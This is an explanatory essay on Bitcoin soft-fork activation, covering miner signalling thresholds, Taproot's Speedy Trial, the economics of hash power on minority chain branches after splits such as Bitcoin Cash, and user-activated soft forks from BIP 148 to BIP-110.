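*Version bits with lock-in by height* (BIP 8; Fry and Dashjr, 2017) objects that BIP 9 lets a small minority of miners veto a change. It now recommends a threshold of 1,815 blocks out of 2,016, or 90%. It also sets deadlines by block number instead of by date. If much of the hash power suddenly leaves, blocks arrive more slowly and fewer counting periods fit before a fixed date, but a deadline set in blocks always allows the same number of periods. BIP 8 can also make signalling compulsory just before the deadline, which was its most disputed feature.

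By early 2021, developers had spent more than a year discussing how to activate Taproot, a soft fork that added a new way to lock coins. *Taproot activation proposal "Speedy Trial"* (Harding, 2021) described a compromise that Russell O'Connor had suggested. Miners would have about three months to reach 90% signalling, but signalling would not be compulsory. If they reached it, nodes would start enforcing the rules about six months after the count of signals began. Otherwise, developers could quickly try another method.

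The late start of enforcement replaced most of the delay that earlier soft forks had before miners' signals were counted. Miners could signal soon after the software's release, while exchanges and other node owners would have months to upgrade before enforcement. Harding worried that if too little of the economy enforced the new rules, some users might accept a long chain of blocks that others rejected. A count of miners' signals can't rule this out because it doesn't show which software exchanges run.

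The three methods compare as follows:

| | BIP 66 | BIP 9 | Taproot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 950 of the last 1,000 blocks | 1,916 of 2,016 | 1,815 of 2,016 |
| **Time allowed** | No limit | One year | About three and a half months |
| **Wait before enforcement** | None | Two weeks | Until block 709,632 |

*BIP 341*, the document that defines Taproot, gives the dates and the activation block. Developers modified BIP 9 instead of adopting BIP 8, partly to save time. One of them explained in the *BIP341* discussion opened by ajtowns (2021) that miners could have manipulated the timestamps in their blocks so that the whole signalling window appeared to pass without a count. The modified version closed this loophole by guaranteeing at least one count.

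Taproot locked in quickly. ForkLog quoted the developer Pieter Wuille's announcement on 12 June 2021 that 1,815 blocks had signalled by block 687,284. That was 1,845 blocks into the period, so more than 98% of blocks had signalled. At that rate, Taproot would have passed a 95% threshold too, so the lower threshold turned out to be unnecessary. The shorter deadline may have helped by putting pressure on miners. Enforcement began 11 periods, or about five months, after lock-in.

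Harding had warned that a short deadline might encourage false signals, and it apparently did. F2Pool mined the first block under the new rules, and AntPool mined the next two. None of the three blocks included any Taproot payments, although some of those payments offered high fees. Bitcoin Optech (2021) suggested that the pools might have signalled falsely, or that they might have been using upgraded nodes to choose a branch and older software to choose transactions, which would have been safe.

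In a reply to *Taproot activates* (Folkson, 2021), the pseudonymous developer 0xB10C relayed F2Pool's explanation that it had upgraded only a few weeks before enforcement began. F2Pool had therefore signalled months before it was ready, but it was ready in time. It left Taproot payments out of its blocks because its nodes never received them. *P2TR spending transactions missing from F2Pool and AntPool blocks (2021)* (0xB10C, 2022) traced this to F2Pool's own modifications, which disconnected its nodes from others running the new software. AntPool had tested a new version but didn't install it until after Taproot was active.

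According to 0xB10C, pools likely signaled before they were ready because they were under intense public pressure to set the bit, and because those with modified software needed longer to test an upgrade. Speedy Trial made this fairly harmless by leaving months to prepare. In practice, setting the bit had become a promise to be ready by November rather than a statement that the miner was already ready.

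Taproot was also safer than BIP 66 for miners who broke that promise. Old software made invalid blocks automatically under BIP 66, but Bitcoin Optech explained before Taproot's activation that a miner could make one only by deliberately breaking the rules or disabling safety measures already in the software. A threshold high enough for one change may therefore be too low for another.

Some developers still thought that Speedy Trial gave miners too much power. In *Speedy Trial*, a mailing-list dispute from 2022, one participant called the method "still a miner veto" in reply to another, who recalled that when people were proposing compulsory signalling for Taproot, much of the hash power lacked firmware that could signal. A missing signal may mean opposition, indifference or old equipment, and all three count as a refusal.

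### When the pool signals for its miners

A pool's operator usually chooses the signal for all its members, even though they supply the hash power behind it. Suppose the operator of the 10% pool in the earlier example refuses to signal for a change that members with nine tenths of the pool's hash power want. At a 95% threshold, the operator can block the change even though the members who oppose it have only 1% of all hash power.

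The members can end this veto by leaving, but only if half of them move to pools that signal, and each member has little influence alone. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* suggests that newer systems such as Stratum v2 could eventually let machine owners build their own blocks and choose which rules to follow. This would bring the vote closer to a vote by the owners of the hash power, but many more of them would have to pay attention.

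A mining pool operator's signal is a better predictor of whether a soft fork will hold than a poll of the pool's members, because the operator also runs the node that determines which blocks the pool will build on. Members who disagree affect enforcement only if they leave the pool, and they may leave between lock-in and activation, when the software no longer counts signals.

Notland and colleagues found that the concentration of mining in a few pools did not noticeably affect how decentralised decisions about Bitcoin's rules were. Pools may rarely veto a popular change, because doing so would lose them members and might lower the value of the coins they earn. But the study relies mainly on rule changes that took place, so it may understate the power of pools to stop a proposal by leaving its signalling bit unset.

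## Hash power, difficulty and price on a minority branch

If the chain splits despite miners' signals, both branches inherit a difficulty set for the miners' combined hash power. Miners on the smaller branch therefore find blocks too slowly until its next difficulty adjustment, and its coin is usually worth less. Whether the branch survives depends on how its price, hash power and difficulty adjust to one another.

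### The wait for the first retarget

A branch with a share *h* of the old hash power gains a block every 10/*h* minutes on average, so 2,016 blocks take 14/*h* days. The table assumes that the split comes just after a retarget and that no miners change sides.

| Share of hash power | Time between blocks | Wait for first retarget | Time until blocks take ten minutes again |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 20 minutes | 28 days | 28 days |
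| **10%** | 100 minutes | 140 days | 175 days |
| **1%** | 16 hours 40 minutes | 3.8 years | 5.1 years |

The smaller branches need more than one retarget because each retarget can cut difficulty to no less than a quarter of its previous value. On a branch with 10% of the hash power, the first retarget brings the time between blocks down to 25 minutes, and getting back to ten minutes takes another 35 days. A branch with 1% needs four retargets.

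A split halfway through a retarget period brings the next difficulty adjustment sooner than a split at the start, but makes the adjustment smaller because the calculation includes the fast blocks from before the split. A branch with half the hash power would wait 14 days instead of 28. Its difficulty would then fall by only a third, leaving its blocks about 13 minutes apart.

On a branch with 10% of the hash power, six confirmations take ten hours, and miners wait about a week before they can spend a reward. If the block size limit is the same, the branch also has room for a tenth as many payments. Users may bid up fees for the scarce space, but *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery* found that higher fees usually made little difference to miners compared with the gap in price.

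While the two branches have equal difficulty, a given machine finds as many blocks on either one, even though blocks arrive more slowly on the smaller branch. The machine's owner earns less there because the smaller branch's coin is worth less. If that coin trades at 10% of the other's price, a miner gives up 90% of what each block would have paid on the larger branch. At that price and Bitcoin's block reward of late November 2026, mining 2,016 blocks would cost the branch's miners about $340 million in lost income. More miners would share this cost and shorten the wait, but they wouldn't reduce the total. The same calculation applies to the BIP-110 branch, which stalled after the split of August 2026.

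*Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience* simulated splits with a difficulty retarget every 2,016 blocks, as in Bitcoin, and every 144 blocks, or about once a day at the normal pace. In a statistical model predicting which branch won, economic weight accounted for 77% of the predictive power with daily retargets, and the commitment of mining pools for 11%. With Bitcoin's longer interval, the figures were 20% and 53%. A longer interval gives more influence to pools willing to lose money. The simulations probably understate these losses, because neither coin's price could move more than 20% from its level before the split. The cheaper coin was thus always worth at least two thirds as much as the other, whereas Bitcoin Cash was worth only about a tenth as much as Bitcoin.

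### When miners are indifferent between two coins

Let *P* be a coin's price, *R* the number of coins in a block reward and *D* the difficulty. The number of blocks a machine finds per day is proportional to 1/*D*, so a miner who cares only about income is indifferent between branches A and B when

*P*ᴬ*R*ᴬ/*D*ᴬ = *P*ᴮ*R*ᴮ/*D*ᴮ.

Just after a split, the rewards and difficulties are the same on both branches, so the coin with the higher price pays better. Once both difficulties have adjusted, each is proportional to the branch's hash power, *H*, multiplied by its target time between blocks. If the two branches have the same reward and the same target time, the condition becomes

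*H*ᴬ/*H*ᴮ = *P*ᴬ/*P*ᴮ.

Hash power therefore settles in proportion to price. If coin B is worth a fraction *k* of coin A, coin B's share of hash power is *k*/(1 + *k*). A coin worth 10% as much gets 9.1% of the hash power, and one worth 5% as much gets 4.8%. If nobody will buy the coin, mining it is unprofitable at any difficulty.

*Greedy but Cautious* (Bissias, Levine and Thibodeau, 2019) derived this equilibrium and compared it with data from December 2018 to June 2019. Hash power closely followed the prediction for Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, and for Ethereum and Ethereum Classic. One exception came in May 2019, when somebody exploited a software bug that delayed Bitcoin Cash blocks. But all these coins had already survived their splits, so the data don't show that a new branch will last long enough to reach the equilibrium.

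BitMEX Research's *The Bitcoin Cash Difficulty Adjustment Mechanism* (2017) gives an example of how hash power might move after a price change. In the example, Bitcoin Cash's price doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 bitcoins. Its difficulty adjusts within a day, while Bitcoin's takes about two weeks.

| Stage | Bitcoin Cash's share of hash power | Time between Bitcoin blocks | Time between Bitcoin Cash blocks |
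|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the price rise** | 16.7% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| **Just after it** | 100% | No blocks | 1.7 minutes |
| **After Bitcoin Cash's difficulty adjusts** | 33.3% | 12.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| **After Bitcoin's difficulty adjusts** | 28.6% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

In practice, not every miner would move at once, and the stability of the split depends on how many do. Bissias and colleagues simulated two coins with 5% of hash power permanently loyal to each, while the rest moved gradually towards whichever paid more. When 0.05% of hash power moved after each block, each coin's share stayed close to the equilibrium. When 0.25% or more moved, the shares swung between the limits set by the loyal miners, because too many miners, each reacting sensibly to the current difficulty, moved before it could change.

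### How a falling price can feed on itself

When the price rises, it attracts miners, who quickly find the blocks needed to raise the difficulty. Difficulty adjusts more slowly after a price fall because miners leave, and those who remain have to find the blocks needed to lower it. If the price in BitMEX's example fell back from 0.4 to 0.2 bitcoins and Bitcoin Cash was left with only 3% of the hash power, its blocks would arrive about 95 minutes apart.

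Slow payments and weak security can both put off buyers. Security is weaker with fewer miners because it costs less to rewrite recent payments. If these problems lower the price again, more miners leave and blocks slow further. The loop can stop once difficulty has fallen enough to make mining profitable, but only if somebody keeps mining until then.

Adjusting difficulty after every block shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. *Using Economic Risk to Model Miner Hash Rate Allocation in Cryptocurrencies* (2018) simulated a 50% fall in Bitcoin Cash's price under the faster difficulty rule the coin had adopted by then. The time between blocks rose by 50% for at least a day, and at its worst it doubled. In this model, miners spread their hash power over several coins to reduce risk, so they don't all leave as soon as one coin becomes less profitable.

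Bissias and colleagues suggest that a weaker coin could break the loop by paying larger block rewards. Suppose a currency with 20 million coins doubles its block reward from 3.125 to 6.25 coins. The extra coins add about 0.8% to the supply over a year, so if the currency's total value stays the same, each coin loses less than 1% while miners earn nearly twice as much. But buyers may doubt that the increase will be the last, and the price could then fall by much more.

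### Bitcoin Cash's emergency rule

Bitcoin Cash's developers expected it to have too few miners after it split from Bitcoin in August 2017. Bitcoin Magazine argued that if all miners simply maximised their profits, they would stay on Bitcoin and the new chain would freeze. Bitcoin Cash Node's *UAHF Technical Specification* (2017) therefore included an emergency rule that cut difficulty by 20% if six blocks took 12 hours or more.

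The rule lowered difficulty much faster than an ordinary retarget on a very small branch. With 1% of the hash power, ten consecutive cuts would take about a week and reduce the time between blocks from nearly 17 hours to under two. The rule was less useful for a branch with 10%, where six blocks take only ten hours on average and a cut happens only when, by chance, blocks arrive more slowly than average.

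The rule could lower difficulty within hours, but difficulty could rise only at the ordinary retarget, after 2,016 blocks. Miners could therefore wait for a few emergency cuts, mine 2,016 blocks at the lower difficulty and return to Bitcoin when the difficulty rose. Bitcoin Magazine reported that some miners seemed either to be accepting temporary losses or to be coordinating to trigger the cuts. The rule kept the chain moving, but with long delays followed by bursts of blocks.

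### Loyal miners and fickle miners

*Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash*, by Kwon and colleagues, analyses this behaviour as a game between two coins that can be mined with the same machines. A miner can work only on the larger coin, work only on the smaller one, or switch whenever a change in difficulty makes the other more profitable, which the paper calls fickle mining. Loyal miners are those who keep mining the smaller coin after its difficulty has risen.

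Suppose the smaller coin is worth 10% as much as the larger one. Loyal miners have 2% of the hash power and fickle miners 18%, and both coins retarget every 2,016 blocks. When the smaller coin's difficulty is low enough for the loyal miners alone, the fickle miners join them. Together they find a block every minute and finish the retarget period in 1.4 days. Difficulty then rises tenfold and the fickle miners leave. The loyal miners now find a block every 100 minutes, so they need 140 days to bring the difficulty down again. (The model has no limit on how far a single retarget can go.)

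The next table gives a machine's average income over the whole cycle, where 1 is what it would earn if everybody mined the larger coin.

| Choice | Average income |
|---|---|
| **Mine only the larger coin** | 1.02 |
| **Switch with difficulty** | 1.06 |
| **Stay loyal to the smaller coin** | 0.54 |

Fickle miners, who switch between the coins, earn the most, mostly at the expense of loyal miners. The loyal miners mine the slow blocks that bring difficulty down, and the fickle miners then take most of the easy ones. Yet if nobody switched and 9.1% of hash power stayed on the smaller coin, every machine would earn 1.10, which is more than even the fickle miners earn by switching.

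The game has two types of equilibrium. In one, the coins coexist stably, with no miners switching and hash power in proportion to price. In the other, the only loyal miners are supporters of the smaller coin who would mine it whatever it paid. Without such supporters, nobody mines the coin after its difficulty rises. The difficulty can't fall without new blocks, so the chain stops for good. Kwon and colleagues call this the coin's complete downfall.

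Suppose the smaller coin has almost no loyal miners, and fickle miners have a share *f* of all hash power. Their visits raise the coin's difficulty to match *f*, so a miner who stays after they leave earns *k*/*f*, where *k* is the coin's price relative to the larger coin's, compared with 1 on the larger coin. Staying pays, and the smaller coin can recover, only if *f* is less than *k*. In the paper's example, the smaller coin is worth 30% as much as the larger one and fickle miners have 20% of the hash power. A loyal miner earns 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, so miners return to the smaller coin. If fickle miners had 40%, a loyal miner would earn only 0.75.

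Once the share of hash power that switches passes a tipping point, loyal miners are worse off staying. When they leave, the coin depends on a few committed supporters.

Coexistence is an equilibrium only if each miner outside the committed group is very small. If individual miners are large enough to affect difficulty noticeably, the paper finds only equilibria in which the committed supporters are alone on the minority branch. Kwon and colleagues argue that real miners are small enough because pool members can choose a coin for themselves. This assumption is weaker for any pool whose operator chooses for everyone.

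### What happened to Bitcoin Cash

Kwon and colleagues tracked prices, difficulty and hash power from August 2017 to December 2018. Under the emergency rule, Bitcoin Cash repeatedly ran short of loyal miners. When hash power surged, 2,016 blocks took about three days instead of two weeks. When it dropped, a single block sometimes took about four hours. From 2 to 4 October 2017, only five miners worked on the chain, and two of them found about 70% of the blocks.

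Fickle miners had close to 40% of the two coins' combined hash power at an early peak and more than half in November 2017. By then the price of Bitcoin Cash had jumped, at times to about 0.4 bitcoins. The paper estimates that the price would have had to reach at least 0.5 bitcoins to reverse the growth of fickle mining. Hash power didn't always move as the model predicts, especially when the two coins were about equally profitable, so the model is better at explaining the large swings than at predicting each change of direction.

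A new difficulty rule ended this phase on 13 November 2017. The rule set the difficulty of each block from the work done and time taken over roughly the previous 144 blocks, according to Bitcoin Cash Node's *November 13th Bitcoin Cash Hardfork Technical Details* (2017). Difficulty could now rise as quickly as it fell, so miners who switched chains had less time to collect easy blocks. Kwon and colleagues found that the distribution of hash power then moved close to one in which both chains coexist.

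They warned that software could bring the problem back by automatically switching machines between the two coins whenever prices or difficulty changed. Such a program would take about 50 lines of code. In December 2018, Bitcoin Cash was worth about 5% as much as Bitcoin, so they predicted that Bitcoin Cash's loyal miners would leave if 5% of the two coins' combined hash power switched automatically.

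Some of this instability returned. Ilie, Werner and colleagues (2020) found in *Unstable Throughput* that Bitcoin Cash had more hours with either many blocks or none than Bitcoin did, and that the pattern repeated daily. The 144-block average gave each block the same weight until it dropped out of the calculation. When a burst of quick blocks dropped out a day later, the average time per block rose, so difficulty fell and miners rushed in again. Bitcoin Cash then had about 3% as much hash power as Bitcoin, so a small share of Bitcoin's miners could cause a large swing.

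freetrader, Toomim and colleagues (2020), in *2020-NOV-15 ASERT Difficulty Adjustment Algorithm (aserti3-2d)*, proposed a rule without a moving window. It compares the time since a fixed starting block with the time that the blocks found since then should have taken. For every two days that the chain is behind schedule, difficulty halves, and for every two days ahead, it doubles. According to Bitcoin Cash Node's *2020-NOV-15 Network Upgrade Specification* (2020), the rule took effect on 15 November 2020.

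Under this rule, if a branch suddenly lost 90% of its hash power, its blocks would be about 20 minutes apart after six days and 11 minutes apart after 13 days. Under Bitcoin's rule, they would stay 100 minutes apart for 140 days.

Bitcoin Cash has not suffered a complete downfall. In 2025 it was still trading, at roughly half a percent of bitcoin's price, a much smaller fraction than in December 2018. Its survival doesn't disprove the prediction about automatic switching, which was that the chain would lose its loyal miners, though a few supporters might keep it going. But Bissias and colleagues give a reason for more optimism, which is that profit-seeking miners who move gradually bring hash power back to a level at which both chains coexist. Bitcoin Cash's long decline in price relative to bitcoin also explains its small share of hash power more simply than fickle mining does.

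### The contest between Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin SV

Bitcoin Cash itself split on 15 November 2018 in a dispute over a planned update. The update's supporters, known as the ABC side, included Roger Ver and Jihan Wu, a co-founder of Bitmain. The opposing side, led by Craig Wright and Calvin Ayre, created Bitcoin SV. Kwon and colleagues report that each side tried to build the longer chain, hoping to reunite the currency under its own rules.

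Both sides used more hash power than they could pay for with the coins they mined. Under the equal-profit condition, a coin worth 5% as much as Bitcoin should have 4.8% of the two chains' combined hash power. If supporters raise this share to 10%, difficulty rises and each of their machines earns only 45% of what it could earn on Bitcoin, so they give up the other 55% to continue the contest.

The higher difficulty also drove away miners who didn't care which side won, so the contest left both chains less decentralised. When it began, only five miners were working on the ABC chain, all committed to it, and one at times had about 60% of its hash power. Bitcoin SV depended on a similarly small group.

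The contest ended after nine days, when the SV side gave up trying to win the whole currency. Other miners then returned, and each coin's share of hash power moved towards the level its price could support. The SV side's coin survived, but its heavy spending on mining had not reunited the currency. If the fork was bilateral, no amount of mining could have reunited the chains.

### How Ethereum Classic survived

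Ethereum Classic began when some users and miners rejected Ethereum's 2016 hard fork, which reversed the effects of a large theft. These miners had their own reasons to keep mining under the old rules, and the branch's coin soon had a market price.

Ethereum Classic also had an advantage over a minority branch of Bitcoin. Kwon and colleagues note that Ethereum and Ethereum Classic both adjust difficulty over short periods, so the smaller branch didn't have to mine 2,016 blocks before its difficulty could fall. They add that the smaller coin's complete downfall in their model may not occur when the larger coin adjusts this quickly. When miners crowd onto the larger coin, its difficulty soon rises and the smaller one becomes attractive again, so hash power may swing back and forth instead.

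Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, so it no longer competed with Ethereum Classic for miners. Many machines could no longer mine their most valuable coin. Some of their owners could switch to Ethereum Classic, but the idle machines could also be used to attack it.

### Protection from the majority's machines

Even a branch with a market price, a fast difficulty rule and loyal miners is vulnerable to attack if a much larger coin uses the same machines. Suppose the branch has 5% of the two coins' combined hash power. A pool with 10% could switch from the larger coin for a few hours and supply two thirds of the hash power on the branch. The pool could deposit the branch's coins at an exchange, trade them for another currency, withdraw that currency, and then publish a longer chain that leaves out the deposit. Its machines would lose little value if the attack destroyed the smaller coin,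 because the pool could use them to mine the larger one again.

Kwon and colleagues estimate that during the quiet periods of 2017, an attacker needed only 1–2% of the combined hash power of Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash to spend Bitcoin Cash twice. Bissias and colleagues cite a study that found a theft of around $100,000 could make such an attack worthwhile for Bitcoin miners. Attackers did rewrite parts of Ethereum Classic's history in 2019 and 2020. Lowering difficulty faster doesn't protect against these attacks, because the attacker needs to outpace only the miners who remain.

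Merged mining is one possible defence. It lets a machine mine both coins at once, so miners can protect the smaller coin without giving up income from the larger one. BitMEX Research thought Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash might eventually adopt it, but not while their supporters were so hostile to each other. Kwon and colleagues add that most projects avoid merged mining because it is complex to set up and creates extra work for miners.

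A branch can also change its mining puzzle so that the majority's machines no longer work on it. But then its own supporters can't use their existing specialised machines either, and the branch has to attract new miners just when its coin is most uncertain. In *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies*, Cheung, Leonardos and colleagues (2021) studied three years of data on Bitcoin, Bitcoin Cash, Ethereum and Litecoin. In their model, miners who can move freely put all their machines on the most profitable coin, while miners who are less mobile or want to spread their risk divide them among several. Incompatible machines therefore make miners less likely to leave the branch suddenly, and make it harder for a larger coin's miners to attack it.

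## When users enforce a rule that miners have not adopted

A branch is much more likely to succeed if miners join it before a split than after. In a user-activated soft fork, node owners try to pressure miners into joining early by installing software that will enforce a new rule from a set date or block, whether or not miners have signalled for it. If miners ignore the rule, these nodes reject their blocks, and the miners can't sell the coins from those blocks to anyone who relies on such a node.

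### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Here the drivers are users who want a new rule and miners who don't, and the crash is a chain split. The table gives invented payoffs, with the users' payoff listed first.

| | Miners adopt the rule | Miners refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Users enforce it** | 3, 1 | −2, −2 |
| **Users back down** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

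There are two stable outcomes. If users are certain to enforce the rule, miners do better by adopting it. If miners are certain to refuse, users do better by backing down. Let *x* be the miners' estimate of the chance that users will enforce the rule. Adopting is worth 2 − *x* to the miners and refusing is worth 3 − 5*x*, so they adopt if *x* is above one quarter.

Users who install software with a fixed deadline are trying to make miners give way, much as a driver in a game of chicken can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve. But the users' commitment is weaker, since anyone can reinstall the old software, and an exchange whose customers are stuck on a stalled branch has a strong reason to do so.

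The strength of the threat also depends on how many coins the users enforcing the rule buy. Suppose they buy so few that a split lowers the miners' payoff only from 3 to 2.9. Refusing the rule is then better for the miners whatever the users do. This is no longer a game of chicken, because a split would still badly hurt the users but would barely affect the miners.

Just after a split, miners earn more from whichever coin has the higher price. If prices are proportional to demand, a miner interested only in income will adopt the users' rule when it expects more than half of the demand to go to the enforcing branch. The number of nodes enforcing the rule matters to such a miner only as a clue to what buyers will do.

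### BIP 148, BIP 91 and SegWit2x

The best-known user-activated soft fork was an attempt to force miners to accept SegWit. Miners could signal for SegWit from November 2016, but in early 2017 only around 30% of blocks did so, below the 95% that BIP 9 required. Several large pools wanted a hard fork to raise the block size limit.

In March 2017, a pseudonymous developer called shaolinfry proposed BIP 148. From 1 August, nodes running it would reject every block that didn't signal for SegWit. The proposal left SegWit's rules and threshold unchanged, because a chain on which every block signals meets any threshold. Most nodes already had software that would enforce SegWit after lock-in, so BIP 148's supporters only had to get miners to signal.

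On 23 May, more than 50 companies, including pools with over 80% of hash power, announced the New York Agreement. They agreed to activate SegWit at an 80% threshold and then double the block size limit with a hard fork within six months. This plan became known as SegWit2x. In June, the chip maker Bitmain published a plan for its own hard fork in case BIP 148 split the chain.

The developer James Hilliard had meanwhile written BIP 91, which made the agreement's first half compatible with BIP 148. If 269 of 336 blocks signalled for BIP 91, miners running it would reject any block that didn't signal for SegWit. BIP 148 had the same requirement, but under BIP 91 miners would enforce it themselves. BIP 91 locked in on 21 July and took effect two days later. On 1 August, the chain with the most work already satisfied BIP 148, so nodes enforcing BIP 148 accepted it.

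Supporters of larger blocks launched Bitcoin Cash that day. SegWit locked in about a week later and became active on 24 August, before its signalling deadline of 15 November.

The second half of the New York Agreement, a hard fork, failed. Many users and some businesses opposed it, several signatories withdrew, and futures on the SegWit2x coin traded far below those on the existing one. On 8 November, about a week before the planned fork, leading supporters called it off because they had not built enough consensus.

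### Whether the threat or the compromise moved miners

Supporters of user-activated soft forks say that BIP 148 forced miners to signal for SegWit. The timing is consistent with this claim, since pools that had withheld their signals for months began requiring one another to signal for SegWit nine days before the deadline. BIP 91's text mentioned avoiding a chain split as BIP 148's date approached, and Bitmain is unlikely to have planned for a split that it considered impossible.

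The other explanation is that miners accepted SegWit because the New York Agreement promised them larger blocks. The signatories committed to the agreement more than two months before the BIP 148 deadline, and few miners had said they would enforce BIP 148. Without the agreement, BIP 148's supporters might have ended up on a small branch of the blockchain.

In *BIP-110 Post Mortem* (2026), Jameson Lopp, a co-founder of the custody company Casa, dismisses 2017 as a precedent because BIP 91 kept BIP 148 from splitting the chain. But a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, so BIP 148 may still have influenced miners. The deadline probably explains why miners acted in July, and the compromise explains how so many could act together. It is unknown whether the exchanges would have refused non-signalling blocks in August.

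The order of the compromise also mattered, because SegWit's supporters got what they wanted first and the miners then had little left to withhold when others abandoned the larger limit. The collapse of SegWit2x is clearer evidence of users' power than SegWit's success, because SegWit2x's backers gave up even though miners with most of the hash power had pledged support at the start.

### A simulation of contested soft forks

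In *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery*, Foytik, Shetty and colleagues simulated many splits to find out how much economic support a soft fork needs, which a single dispute can't show. They ran real copies of Bitcoin Core, so the software checked blocks and chose branches as it would on the live network. They scripted the human decisions, such as which branch a pool would mine.

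The full network had 60 nodes, representing eight mining pools, 24 businesses and 28 individual users. The researchers set a node's economic weight at 70% of the coins it held plus 30% of the volume it traded. They based these amounts on data from February 2026. Businesses had about 96.5% of all economic weight, and four exchanges had roughly two thirds. Of 1,374 runs, 1,330 were valid.

Each run began with some pools and businesses enforcing a tighter rule and the rest running the old software. Once the split had lasted a while, the coins' prices moved apart. Economic weight had the greatest influence on each price, followed by the state of the branch and its hash power. A pool that preferred one branch stayed on it until its losses exceeded a limit. This limit was the strength of the pool's preference multiplied by the largest loss it would consider. For example, a pool with a strength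 of 0.6 and a maximum loss of 30% would tolerate an 18% loss.

The researchers name economic weight as the main determinant and find these approximate thresholds:

| Economic weight behind the new rule | Result |
|---|---|
| **Below 45–50%** | The old rules win, whatever the pools prefer |
| **Between the two thresholds** | The result depends on which pools are committed and how much they will lose |
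| **Above 78–82%** | The new rule wins, though committed opponents can delay it |

Within the middle range, they also put a threshold at about 74%, above which businesses and neutral pools keep moving to the new rule without further persuasion. In one run, the new rule started with 90% of the hash power but only 7% of the economic weight, and it lost after seven reorganisations.

The lower threshold is close to the one half from the simple calculation, but it isn't sharp, since the new rule won one group of runs with 45% of economic weight. Economic weight also ranked below the commitment of mining pools when difficulty adjusted every two weeks, as it does in Bitcoin.

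The strangest result came from a set of runs in which 60–70% of economic weight supported the new rule. The rule won when 20% of committed hash power favoured it but lost when 30% did. Foytik and colleagues place the reversal at about 21.4%, where their model moves Foundry from the old rule's supporters to the new rule's. Foundry was the largest pool, with about 30% of the hash power.

Below that point, Foundry opposes the new rule at first, until it loses more than it can tolerate and has to switch, and neutral pools follow. Above it, Foundry supports the new rule from the start, but the remaining opponents, AntPool and F2Pool, hold out. The researchers conclude that winning a large pool's public support can backfire.

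Their other data cast doubt on this conclusion. In a random sample of 64 runs with the two-week interval, the new rule lost all 12 runs in which its share of committed hash power was 24.6% or less, and won all 52 in which the share was 26% or more. The researchers treat this as confirmation of the threshold, but here more support helped the new rule instead of hurting it. In another test, where they chose the committed pools at random, the new rule's actual share averaged about 14.6% and it lost all 24 runs. The identity of the largest pool may matter, but these results don't give a campaigner good grounds to conclude that its support is harmful.

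Individual users' nodes had no detectable effect in the model largely because their economic weight was only about 1/2,197 of the businesses' total. The model also omits a possible political effect of running a node, since a large number of enforcing nodes might persuade an exchange to enforce the rule too.

The 20% cap on each coin's price movement is another weakness, because the researchers acknowledge that real prices have moved apart by 80–95% over months. They also assume that nobody can enter the network during a split and that an exchange can't announce its support to influence others. They leave splits with less than 10% of hash power on one side for future work, but in the split that came within weeks of their paper, one side had far less than that.

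### What BIP-110 would have done

Ohm (2025), in *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork*, proposed BIP-110 to limit the images, text and other non-payment data that people store in Bitcoin transactions. The proposal followed a long dispute over whether nodes should filter such data before miners put it in blocks. Ohm argued that someone who stores data pays one miner once, while everyone who runs a full node must download and keep the data but receives none of the fee.

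Seven new rules would have applied for about a year. One would have capped most new output scripts, which specify who can spend coins, at 34 bytes, with a higher cap of 83 bytes for outputs that nobody can spend, which often hold data. Another would have limited most individual pieces of data inside transactions to 256 bytes. The remaining rules would have restricted features of Taproot that people used for data or that developers had reserved for later upgrades. Coins from before activation would have been exempt.

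Ohm conceded that people could still split up or disguise their data, but he wanted to raise the cost of doing so and make clear that such uses were unwelcome. Soon after the draft appeared, Peter Todd demonstrated this by putting its full text into a transaction that complied with the draft's rules. Ohm also conceded that some unusual Taproot coins could be frozen or lost, though he considered this very unlikely.

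The rules could lock in early if 1,109 of the 2,016 blocks in a period signalled, or 55%. Ohm justified this low threshold by the urgency of the problem and the one-year limit. If miners didn't reach it, signalling would become compulsory:

| Block | What BIP-110 nodes would do |
|---|---|
| **961,632** | Begin rejecting blocks without the signal |
| **963,648** | Lock in the data limits |
| **965,664** | Begin enforcing the data limits |
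| **52,416 blocks later** | Stop enforcing them |

This schedule had no failed state. BIP-110 nodes would reject any block in the compulsory period that didn't carry the signal, so the limits were certain to lock in on any branch they accepted that got through the period. However, the software couldn't guarantee that anyone would mine such a branch.

### The case for a last-minute cascade

Lopp, an opponent, collected supporters' claims from articles and posts. Supporters argued that miners would join because setting the bit cost almost nothing, while a miner who didn't set it could lose whole blocks if a majority enforced the rule. They said miners had little reason to take that risk, since the fixed subsidy was worth much more than the fees from stored data.

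They dismissed low early support because each period's count starts from zero. Miners could wait until the deadline was near, and a few large pools could then change the result quickly. They expected the remaining miners to hurry to join once signaling reached about 30–40%.

Suppose setting the bit costs a miner 0.1% of a block reward, and not setting it would lose the whole reward if most miners enforced the rule. By this argument, signalling pays whenever the chance of majority enforcement exceeds 0.1%, so any cautious miner should have signalled months in advance.

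But a miner takes little risk by waiting, because it can still set the bit if signals rise towards 30%. The supporters' own explanation for low early support therefore weakens the case for any miner to signal first. Besides insuring the miner, each signal also helps to impose data limits that the miner may not want.

Signalling also does not protect a miner's block once the main chain contains a block that doesn't signal, because BIP-110 nodes reject everything built on that block. To satisfy those nodes, a miner has to leave the main chain and mine the minority branch, where a block may be worth nothing. The situation has two stable states, much like the six-miner game. Either nearly all miners signal or almost none do. Supporters had described how miners would behave once signalling passed the tipping point, but not how it would reach that point.

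BIP-110's supporters hoped that exchanges and custodians would prepare for activation as a precaution, which would make activation more credible and persuade others to prepare. However, preparing was riskier than they assumed. According to Lopp, Jonathan Bier pointed out in June 2026 that the BIP-110 software still let users create addresses whose coins the new rules could make unspendable. Two weeks before the deadline, developers found that the software contained an eighth rule missing from the published proposal.

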